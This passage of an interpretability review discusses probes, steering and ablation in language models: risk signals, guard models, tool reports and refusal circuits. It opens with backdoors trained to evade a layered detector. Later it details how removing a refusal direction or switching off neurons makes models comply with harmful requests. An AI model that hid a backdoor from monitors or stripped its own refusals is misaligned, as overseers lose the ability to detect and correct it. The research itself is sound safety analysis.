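Because the signals appear at different depths, Min and colleagues combined the scores from all layers, which also made the detector harder to evade. They then trained backdoors to keep the combined score low. Under moderate training pressure, the combined detector still caught every triggered prompt in their three tests, while a version that read only one layer near the end missed 35.0% to 98.5% of them. But under the strongest pressure, the combined detector also missed 76.5% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor.

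In image generation, too, a detector seems to need signals from many layers. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX, a text-to-image transformer with 57 layers, or blocks, of 24 attention heads each. They measured how strongly each head made the image attend to a particular word. A simple classifier used these measurements to identify which of 100 ordinary objects the word named. It was right 99.6% of the time with all the blocks and 90.2% with the best single block, which was in the middle of the network. Several other blocks gave less than 60% on their own.

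Zhang and colleagues conclude that the blocks contribute complementary information. The comparison is uneven, though, because the full classifier used 1,368 numbers and the single-block classifiers used 24. Testing 24 heads drawn from the whole network would be fairer. Attention weights also show only what each block attends to. They don't accumulate across blocks as the residual stream does, so a late block's attention weights could be uninformative even if its residual stream contained everything the earlier blocks had detected.

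### Readable signals that the model may not use

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, which may have little to do with how the model reaches its own answer. Bricken and colleagues' bioweapon classifiers treated requests for academic formatting, such as a 2,000-word limit or italic headers, as a sign of harmlessness because such requests were more common among the harmless training prompts. When the researchers added these requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. The middle layer encoded the formatting, but this doesn't show that the model used it to judge harm.

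Jiao and Anderson compared the internal signals of three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, with the models' own verdicts. They used 180 pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one example, the parameters of a login tool changed from "username" and "password" to "u" and "p" and lost their explanations. The benchmark counts the version with less information as unsafe.

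The guards' decision margins ranked the unsafe version in each pair higher no more often than chance, but a single direction in their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. In Qwen3-4B, which is not a guard model, a single direction ranked 98% correctly. That figure fell to 54% when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the signal is specific to the tool in use and does not reflect poor documentation in general.

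A model can thus encode a clear signal that doesn't affect its verdict, and some models that act on their own also encode signals that have no effect. It is less clear that a guard is wrong to give the same rating to two identical sets of messages and actions. Jiao and Anderson did not rerun the agents after changing the descriptions, so "unsafe" here means only that the benchmark treats missing information as a hazard.

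The guards did better on harmful content, such as instructions for weaponising a drone, where their margins ranked more than 70% of 258 pairs correctly. In the two general-purpose models that Jiao and Anderson examined, the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost unrelated through most layers. If late layers combined all signs of harm into one decision, the two directions should become more alike in those layers.

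Jiao and Anderson also checked for this separation in the guards, using examples from a single benchmark. But they first removed the direction that distinguished all unsafe trajectories from safe ones. A general verdict of "unsafe" would probably lie along that direction, so the test can't show whether the guards form such a verdict.

Showing that a model uses a signal takes an intervention. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tried this with models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe at layer 31, at the end of the 32-layer network, predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. Mann and colleagues then removed the five units that mattered most to the probe and tested the model on 200 questions:

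| Intervention at layer 31 | All questions correct | Object-identification questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top unit forced to extreme values | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top five units removed together | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random units removed | 54.5% | 100.0% |

Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA has "a fragile late bottleneck", but the overall drop is only four answers. Even if all four went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.125. The drop on object identification is one question in twelve, and it could come from a single question if that group was small. (One caption in the paper reports an average drop of 30.1% from removing single units, which contradicts the results in the table and the text.)

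Removing these five units left overall accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests they are not a bottleneck, since a bottleneck should control the answer. The other two models were even less affected. Removing the ten units that mattered most to the probe lowered PaliGemma-3B's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and left Qwen2-VL-7B's unchanged. Removing about half of all the units at a late layer lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by one point and raised Qwen2-VL's by two. PaliGemma's result is more convincing because its accuracy started at 97% and had more room to fall than Qwen2-VL's, which started at only 55%.

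## Risk signals and tool reports that a model encodes but does not act on

A model may not use a risk signal in its decision even if a probe can read that signal in the model's state. The vision–language results suggested this, since removing the units that mattered most to a probe hardly affected the models' answers. Studies of financial advice, gambling, building inspection and tool use each found a readable signal that has little or no effect on what the model does.

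A late component may still combine evidence in these models, but it would have to leave out some of the information they encode. Its inputs may not include the features that are easiest to read.

### A financial risk that the model can quote

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested whether a model's investment advice reflects a risk the model has read about. They took the annual reports of twelve US companies and, for each one, wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They measured how much this paragraph raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation, compared with five neutral paragraphs of the same length. They extended each document from 2,000 tokens to as many as 128,000 by adding unrelated accounting and legal text.

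In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the risk paragraph raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points at 2,000 tokens. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the increases were 0.1 and 0.4 points, no more than irrelevant paragraphs produced. Yet when Liu and Liu asked the model directly about the risk, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length.

The model also kept some ability to rank risks. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each paragraph, from nearly harmless to close to default. Between the mildest and the most severe version, the probability of "sell" rose by 23 points in short documents but only 4 points in the longest ones. The share of pairs that the model put in the right order fell much less, from 93% to 79%. This looks more like a signal losing strength than like a threshold blocking weak evidence. (Decision margins would show this more reliably than probabilities, because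 the unrelated text also made the model slightly more optimistic.)

### Risk features at the point of decision

To find out where the risk signal is lost, Liu and Liu used an SAE and picked the 24 features that differed most between sentences labelled as being about risk and sentences labelled as not. At a length of 2,000 tokens, these features were about 60 times as active on the risk paragraph as on a neutral one. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they were about 30 times as active. Their activity on the risk paragraph did not fall with length, so the ratio must have dropped because they became more active on the neutral documents.

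At the last token before the answer, the same features did not distinguish risky documents from neutral ones at any length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the risk paragraph clearly changed the advice. If late layers copied risk features to this position and added them up, the features should have been more active there after a risky paragraph.

The two states can't be identical, though, because the advice depends on the final vector at this position. The SAEs reproduced only 65% to 78% of the variation in the model's states, and the features that respond to sentences about risk may not include the ones that promote "sell". The result is therefore evidence against a combined risk signal that is a sum of these 24 features, but not against every kind of combined risk signal.

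Liu and Liu suggest instead that the last position holds only a pointer to the risk paragraph, whose content stays where the model read it, and that attention then retrieves what the decision needs. Other researchers have proposed similar mechanisms for how language models keep track of the people and objects in a text.

The direct test of this account did not support it. Liu and Liu took the difference between risky and neutral documents at the last position of the short versions and added it at the last position of the longest ones. If this difference pointed to the risk paragraph, the paragraph should have regained some influence. The answer barely changed, and adding a random direction of the same size changed it slightly more. The test doesn't refute the account, because a pointer that depends on the paragraph's location might not work in a document 64 times as long. But the account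 remains an interpretation of a failed search for risk features, without positive evidence.

In another experiment, which matters more for the hypothesis, Liu and Liu removed the main directions of the 24 features from the risk paragraph's own tokens, at a layer where the features were strongly active. This changed the advice no more than removing random directions did. Later layers may have rebuilt the signal from other information, but the experiment gives no evidence that the decision depends on these features.

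### How the risk reaches the advice

Liu and Liu had more success when they intervened on how Qwen3.5 carries information forward. Unlike the transformers described so far, Qwen3.5 uses ordinary attention in only some of its layers. The others use linear attention, which compresses everything the model has read into a fixed-size state and updates that state with every token.

The researchers let the model read a risky and a neutral version of a short document up to the end of the key paragraph. They then combined the running notes from one version with the attention memory from the other and let the model read on. Combining the risky version's attention memory with the neutral version's notes removed 65% of the paragraph's influence. The reverse combination produced 44% of the influence, although the text stored in the attention memory didn't mention the risk. Swapping notes between two neutral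 documents also disturbed the answer, but not in any consistent direction.

Attention carried a similar share. Blocking all heads from attending to the risk paragraph removed 44% to 48% of its influence, while blocking only the heads that attended to it most selectively had no clear effect. The shares for notes and attention can't be added to get a total, because each route affects the other as the model processes the text.

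These results fit poorly with the idea that one late component collects the evidence. The running notes build up in many layers, before the model reaches the question. The results also mostly concern late positions in the text, whereas the hypothesis is about late layers.

The risk paragraph regained its influence when the model first answered a direct question about the risk and then decided with that answer in view. The paragraph then raised the probability of "sell" by 8.5 points, even at 128,000 tokens. An answer written by the researchers worked equally well. With a verbatim copy of the paragraph in place of the answer, the increase was only 1.3 points. At 2,000 tokens, the increase was 0.2 points with the copy and 3.2 points without it.

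A copy of the paragraph right next to the question should activate the same risk features again, although Liu and Liu did not check this. If the decision were a sum of those features, repeating the paragraph should have strengthened its effect.

### Reading a bet and changing it

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that predict the model's own behaviour, whereas the advice study tested risk features that respond to the text. Language models played a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so a bet loses 10% of the stake on average. In each round, the model could stop or choose how much to bet.

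In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected the 200 SAE features in layer 22 that best tracked what share of its balance the model was about to bet. In new games, a linear readout of these features predicted this share modestly, but clearly better than chance. It explained 17% of the variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama, after controlling for the balance and the round number.

Lee and colleagues then compared two directions by adding each to the model's state at six consecutive layers, between about 40% and 60% of the way through the models. One was the direction that the readout relies on. The other came directly from behaviour and was the average state before unusually bold bets minus the average state before unusually cautious ones.

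Each unit of the behavioural direction raised Gemma's bet, as a share of its balance, by 4.6 percentage points. Each unit of the readout direction raised it by 0.8 points, which is within the range for random directions. Removing the behavioural direction lowered the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% in Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. Removing the readout direction had no significant effect in either model.

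Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction used to read out risk is different from the one that controls the bet, but one of their controls suggests a narrower conclusion. When they fitted a readout for the same target to the model's raw activations instead of SAE features, steering along it raised the bets from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They didn't compare this direction with random ones, but the change is large.

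So the model's state contains a readable signal of the coming bet that also seems to influence it, but the version built from 200 sparse features misses the part that has this influence. Perhaps those features respond to things that accompany bold bets, while the influence is spread over many features that the selection left out. The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure, because in Llama the sparse readout still didn't move the bets when it was refitted at each of the six layers.

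Copying the whole state at layer 22 didn't work either. Asking Gemma to set its own target raised its average bet from 5.1% to 21.6% of the balance. When Lee and colleagues copied the layer-22 state from a prompt with this request into one without it, the bets stayed between 6.8% and 8.1%. The model writes several tokens before naming a bet, and it can still use the original prompt through the earlier layers as it writes each one. The information behind the bet therefore probably doesn't all pass through a single layer.

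### Fear neurons and unsafe buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) compared a small set of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a direction in its residual stream. The model labelled 65 buildings as Green (safe), Yellow (restricted) or Red (unsafe) from photographs taken after earthquakes. It labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings Red, and none of the others.

Fear tends to make people more cautious, so Zhou used unrelated photographs of emotional scenes to look for signals of fear in the model. Zhou found 256 MLP neurons that distinguished fearful scenes from neutral ones. Switching them off reduced the model's recognition of fearful scenes by 12.9 percentage points and barely changed its recognition of other emotions. Zhou also calculated a fear direction in layers 22 to 24 of 28 by subtracting the average state for neutral scenes from the average state for fearful ones.

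The table shows what each of these did to the building labels. The counts follow from the published rates and totals.

| Intervention | Unsafe buildings labelled Red (of 37) | Other buildings labelled Red (of 28) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction of the same size added | 12 | 2 |
| 256 fear neurons doubled | 11 | 1 |
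| 256 fear neurons switched off | 11 | 1 |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 9 | 0 |

Adding the direction raised the hit rate by 0.486. Doubling the neurons' activations or switching them off each raised it by only 0.027, or one building. These neurons help the model recognise fear in photographs, but they have no visible role in its judgment of buildings. They also overlapped no more than chance with the neurons that best separated unsafe buildings from the rest.

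The comparison between the neurons and the direction isn't entirely fair, because the doses differ. Adding the direction also raised the share of "fear" answers on the emotional photographs by 46 percentage points, so doubling the neurons may have been a weaker intervention.

The direction also does not look like the output of an integrator. Steering along it made the model more likely to label any building unsafe, and d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.0. This effect resembles that of the constant added to every margin in the toy example. Steering produced 38 Red labels and caught only three more unsafe buildings than the 25 that would have been caught by lowering the cut-off on the model's unsteered scores to give the same number of Red labels.

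Most of the effect arose while the model was describing the damage, before it chose a label. The model bases the label on that description, similar past cases and a set of safety rules. When Zhou added the direction only while the model wrote the description, 17 more unsafe buildings received a Red label. Adding it only while the model chose the label changed the result for one building. The intervention in late layers thus worked mainly by changing the description, which the model then processed again from the first layer.

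### Tool reports that models reject and then use

Tool reports offer a better example of late integration. Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator returns 137 instead of 127. The model can use the reported value, check it or ignore it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by Kawada and Kellis, traces how such a report affects the answer and whether the model's own check also affects it.

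Models often don't act on errors they can detect. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge proposed answers in one set of trials and to solve the same problems with those answers available in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected. On some scientific problems, they adopted up to 99.4%. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid answer when asked to check it but used all of them when solving the problems.

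Separate trials can't show whether a model runs the check without using the result or runs it only when asked. Evidence from inside the models helps a little. In Llama, Kawada and Kellis could decode a direction for whether the proposed answer was valid, but steering along it barely changed the model's answer. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did change the answer, so this kind of signal seems to affect the decision in Gemma but not in Llama. The gambling study is a reason for caution, because a model may still use the information even if steering along one fitted direction has little effect.

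Kawada and Kellis also split the model's state into a part that the model can readily put into words and a remainder. In Llama, the state that controlled the use of the report lay entirely in the remainder, and they found the same separation in Qwen. When they changed the model's answer by intervening on its state, its stated verdict on the report could change afterwards to match. A model's statement that it checked a tool's output is therefore weak evidence that the check determined the answer.

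### Where the report takes over

The answer position becomes as influential as the tool report's position at 79% of depth in Llama and 81% in Qwen. Influence has to shift to the answer position at some depth in any transformer, as in the prompt-injection experiments. But in a 32-layer Llama, 79% of depth is about layer 25, well after layers 15 to 18, where sums, factual answers and answer letters reached the last position. This comparison makes the late shift for tool reports more informative than it would be alone, although the tasks and measurements differ.

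Kawada and Kellis find that, at the handoff, the reported value gains nine times as much support as the correct answer loses. In the Gemma3-27B circuit for injected concepts, by contrast, "Yes" wins mainly because "No" loses support. Late integration evidently doesn't require evidence to suppress a default answer.

Kawada and Kellis describe the combined result with a simple formula. For the reported value and any competing answer,

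final margin = k × prior margin + tilt

The prior margin is the model's preference for the reported value over the competing answer before it sees the report, and the tilt is the push from the report. A model that combined the two by Bayes' rule would give the prior margin a weight of k = 1. In arithmetic tasks, k was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. The models gave the prior margin less weight when a tool reported the value than when a user stated it.

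For example, let k be 0.4 and the tilt 3. If the model initially favours 127 over 137 by a margin of 2, the final margin for 137 is 0.4 × (−2) + 3 = 2.2, and the model adopts the wrong value. If the tool instead reports a less plausible value, over which the model initially favours 127 by 10, the final margin for that value is −1, and the model keeps 127. The model is therefore especially likely to adopt a tool's mistake when it was already inclined to make the same one.

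With k fixed, the formula is only a weighted sum, which a relay could compute. But a report also lowers k below 1, which reduces the weight of everything the model already favoured, and a plain sum would not do that. This suggests added computation, though a formula for the model's behaviour can't show which layers perform it.

### Finding the inputs to a late decision

In the tool studies, a late step apparently combines the reported value with the model's prior preference, but in Llama the model's check of the report contributes little. Late integration can thus be selective, so a model's failure to act on evidence it encodes doesn't refute the hypothesis that late layers combine scattered signals.

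Selective integration makes the hypothesis harder to test. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose 20 neurons that were more active on vulnerable code, and those neurons did affect detection. But the financial and hazard studies show that a set chosen by a similar rule can have no measurable effect on the decision. Even if layer 11 did not use those 20 neurons, it could still combine other signals that are harder to read.

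Searching backward from the answer avoids this problem. Macar and colleagues worked back from the gates to the evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B and found the evidence spread over hundreds of thousands of features. If the inputs to other late decisions are spread as widely, a short list of easily labelled features will usually miss most of those inputs.

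## Refusal of harmful requests

A chat model with safety training declines requests for help with fraud, weapons or harassment, all in much the same way. Many kinds of evidence lead to one yes-or-no outcome, so refusal is a natural place to look for a shared decision.

There is strong evidence that signals of harm combine, but most of it shows this happening near the middle of the network. Research from 2026 suggests that in models that reason in writing, the decision to refuse or comply can come after the writing has started, and that several partly separate mechanisms can produce a refusal.

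### Many harms, one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in every chat model they tested. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Gemma3-27B, no single component had this much control over the detection of injected concepts, and the gates persist when the refusal direction is removed.

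Many heads and MLPs can write to the same direction, though, and many later ones can read from it. The finding therefore shows that signals meet somewhere, but not that any one layer combines them.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced which attention and MLP blocks write the refusal direction in four models. Starting from the layer where the direction had its strongest effect, they found that 28% to 48% of the blocks before that layer accounted for 88% to 101% of the effect. Judging from the published percentages, the layer comes after 13 of 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B and 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In these two models, many blocks have therefore together produced an effective refusal signal by about the halfway point.

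*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined what feeds this signal in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers wrote three harmless requests that come close to sounding harmful, such as how to run a lab experiment with a new bacterium. They then calculated which SAE features in layer 5 would most increase the refusal direction at layer 15. For the bacterium, one of the top features responds to infectious disease, and for a question about getting paid by a client, one responds to scams. Adding such a feature while the model read the request made it refuse, usually with a matching reason, such as the danger of the pathogen. (The matching reason is weak evidence in itself, because a model that has begun to refuse will supply some reason, and the added feature would influence which one.)

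So features for quite different dangers can contribute to the same later signal. But *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* covers only three prompts in one model, and the researchers added features one at a time. It is still unknown whether several weak features together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found a similar order of events in two chat models. One set of features represents harm, another represents refusal, and changing the harm features changes the refusal features.

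In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a stage between recognizing particular dangers and refusing. They traced the strongest connections of a feature that responds to many kinds of harmful request. These led back to earlier features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and forward to refusal features. The features for particular dangers respond mostly in ordinary text, while the general ones respond when a user asks the assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate dangers in its initial training on text, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general "harmful request" feature.

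This is the clearest published example of specific features converging on a general one, but it still isn't a single decision unit. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced the refusal, falling loosely into several groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than one linear classifier.

### When signs of harm are not enough

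If refusal were a plain sum of signs of harm, a strong enough sign should always produce it. Several experiments suggest that it doesn't.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the word "bomb" combine with features for "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate the harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in a conversation where the model had just written the word "bomb" and had not yet refused. Activating a "making a bomb" feature at that point could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6% at any strength tested. Refusal apparently depends on combining a dangerous topic with a request, which takes computation beyond detecting either one, though the evidence comes from a single conversation.

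A similar pattern appears in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 24 layers. According to COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026), the model stops refusing when certain features that respond only to harmful prompts are removed. Adding the same features to harmless prompts has no effect, even at high strength. The features are therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient, as one would expect if a later component also needed a second input. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that strengthening a direction for recognising harm made models interpret ambiguous prompts as more harmful but did not make them refuse more often. Its explanation is that those prompts did not ask for anything forbidden.

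Models also represent harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it, according to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe detects harmful content with 91% accuracy at layer 7, but the refusal settles only around layer 20, at 83% of the model's depth. COAI Research calls this the "knowing-acting gap". Like the gap between recognising a prompt injection and obeying it, this gap is between two different variables. The late refusal is still among the better signs of a late decision in any of these models, although steering worked best earlier, at layers 12 to 17.

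A decision can also draw on only some of what a model encodes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal with moral judgement in OLMo-3-7B. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the model's state from one request to the other. That part covered the k most important directions for moral content:

R(k) = effect of copying only those k directions / effect of the full copy

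| Directions copied (k) | R for moral judgement | R for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement used increasing amounts of the copied content, while refusal's use of it levelled off. A direction for harm alone gave 0.33, so the other moral content seems to add little to refusal. The sample is small, and in a related comparison the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal used the moral content about as much as judgement did (0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement). The signals that a refusal combines evidently depend on the model.

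### Refusals that form while the model writes

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Like other models, it sometimes refuses a harmful request in English but complies with the same request in another language.

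The model seems to detect harm in the Indian languages too. At layer 11, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for the Indian languages. The change in the model's state that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harm direction at every layer.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to see whether refusal words became more likely in later layers:

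| Layer | Change in log-probability of refusal words |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

They describe the effect as fading within about two layers, but their own figures show nearly all of it remaining after two layers, about a third after four, and none at the output.

Adding the direction again at every generated token, however, made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision to refuse forms over the whole course of writing the response, rather than following from the model's harm signal in a single pass through the layers.

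The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments don't establish it. At the output, refusal words had a log-probability of about −38 (roughly two chances in 10¹⁷) with or without the added direction. They may have been so unlikely there because a reasoning model begins by reasoning. A single injection could have influenced the eventual answer without making refusal words more likely at that point. Repeating the injection also adds much more of the direction in total. Adding the direction for only the first 10, 50 or 200 tokens, and counting the final refusals each time, would show how long the decision can still be changed.

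Repeated injection was still less effective at later layers. In a separate test, it restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan interpret this as a sign that the decision to refuse is made around layers 11 and 12, a little past the middle of the model. As with the patching results for vulnerable code, part of the decline could occur because the added vector has a fixed size while the residual stream grows.

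The last layer also affects refusal. Its expert blocks push strongly towards it, and its attention pushes almost as strongly against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless requests. This resembles Gemma3-27B, where an answer is chosen because the signals against it weaken. However, cutting the attention output to a quarter produced fewer refusals (37%), so its effect isn't simply to suppress refusal.

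The overlap in experts across languages also fits poorly with late convergence. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten for each Indian language, but at layer 18, no more than two were. Late layers prepare words in a particular language, which could explain some of this drop, but if the languages shared a late decision, their top experts should overlap more.

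A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also has a late block that promotes refusal and an attention block that opposes it. The version compared here doesn't reason before answering, so the repeated-injection result comes from Sarvam-30B alone, as Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge.

Other work makes the general idea more believable. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the written reasoning and the residual stream both carry a signal for or against refusal. Steering the residual stream had less effect when the researchers kept the reasoning text fixed. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis that made harmless requests look harmful, and the model refused all seven of them. A model processes what it has already written through all its layers, so a decision in its reasoning becomes evidence for the next decision. Still, the probe on the first reasoning token showed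 that the outcome can be fairly predictable from the start.

Even a model that isn't reasoning can refuse partway through a reply. Lindsey and colleagues traced a reply in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a harmful request and then broke off. Harmful-request features combined with features for the start of a new sentence to make the word "However" more likely. The harmful-request features were not enough to interrupt a sentence, so their effect depended on the point in the reply.

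### Several ways to refuse

Studies disagree on whether one direction controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson tested three candidate directions on requests from many categories. Removing one changed 4% of refusals, removing another changed none, and removing the third mostly made the text incoherent. COAI Research reports that a single direction captures nearly all of the control. Prompt format may explain the difference, since COAI Research also found this direction much less effective with the standard chat format. In the larger GPT-OSS-120B, *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found that the refusal direction was the easiest to read but gave only brittle control.

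Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals to help with crime and responses to incomplete questions. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, and the main difference was how the model phrased its refusal. They compare this to a single control knob, and found the same pattern in a Llama and a Qwen model.

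The steering result is weaker evidence for a shared decision than it seems. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push along one also moves the state half as far along the other. The researchers also chose steering strengths that made the models refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and differences are hard to see that close to the maximum. Removing a direction provides stronger evidence. Without the safety direction, the models seldom refused harmful requests, but they still declined 30% to 50% of incomplete questions and other requests unrelated to safety. The SAE features were consistent with this, with a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised features.

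Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked whether two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B use separate circuits or come from two classifiers that feed one shared mechanism. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. At layer 20 of 42, removing features tied to harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features tied to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

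They favour separate circuits, partly because the two sets of features matter at different depths. But two classifiers feeding one mechanism would also produce selective effects at layer 20 if their signals had not yet combined. At layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests weakened both kinds of refusal, as a shared late stage would predict. With only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

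In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two methods to rank individual neurons in four models by how strongly they favour complying with harmful requests, then switched off the top ones. Of all the neurons that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were on both lists. Switching off the neurons on either list still increased refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of requests involving hate or crime rose to between 82% and 95%, while refusals of matched harmless requests stayed at 8% or below. For one of the methods, switching off random neurons in the same layers gave refusal rates of only 26% to 27%.

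Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many sets of neurons that are each sufficient, but they did not test whether any set is necessary. Their result doesn't count against a single decision. In the toy pure sum, any large enough group of contributions moves the margin across zero, and two such groups may share no members. Both lists could act on the same later component. The edits were also less specific than the matched requests suggest. On a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

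### Backup paths and self-repair

Redundancy makes it hard to find a decision by removing one component at a time. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important attention head accounted for only 11.7% of the heads' contribution to refusal, and that it took 67 heads to account for 80%.

Some networks also compensate actively. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer contributed more. A backup path for refusal could work as follows. Suppose a harmful request supplies evidence of 1. Path A carries all of it, and path B carries 70% of whatever A fails to carry. The margin here is the score for refusing minus the score for complying:

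A = 1

B = 0.7 × (1 − A)

margin = −1 + 2A + 2B

| Path removed | Margin | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +1.0 | Refuses |
| A | +0.4 | Refuses |
| B | +1.0 | Refuses |
| A and B | −1.0 | Complies |

Path A contributes 2.0 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.6, because path B then becomes active and contributes 1.4. Removing only B changes nothing, because B is inactive while A is intact. A researcher who removes one path at a time and counts refusals would conclude that neither path matters. Removing both lowers the margin by 2.0, more than three times the sum of the separate effects.

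*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the hidden part by comparing the direct contribution that a removed head would have made with the actual fall in the score of the correct next token. In the example, the difference is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Self-repair is usually incomplete, but many heads in later layers show it, so a weak ablation result for a late component is especially hard to interpret.

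Removing a contributor can cause a smaller drop than expected even without a backup path. *The Hydra Effect* also found late MLPs that lower the leading token's score. If such an MLP lowers the score by less when the token is weaker, removing a contributor also reduces this suppression, which offsets part of the drop. The last-layer attention in Sarvam-30B might have this effect on refusals, though its response to the loss of a contributor is unknown.

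Refusal itself shows signs of backup. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026) found redundant features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones, much like path B. Siu and colleagues found that the blocks outside their main set had almost no effect of their own in Gemma-2-2B but a substantial one in Qwen3-4B, so the amount of backup seems to vary between models.

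Single removals can also exaggerate a component's role. In the model that *SafeDepth* (2026) examined, a probe at layer 16 ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. Yet running or skipping one later layer, such as layer 20 or 21, changed whether the model refused in seven combinations of prompt and layer. Later computation therefore affected these outcomes, but as in the toy pure sum, removing almost any contributor can change the result in a close case. Removing late layers in pairs as well as singly, and reporting the margins, would help show whether these layers do more than add to a sum.
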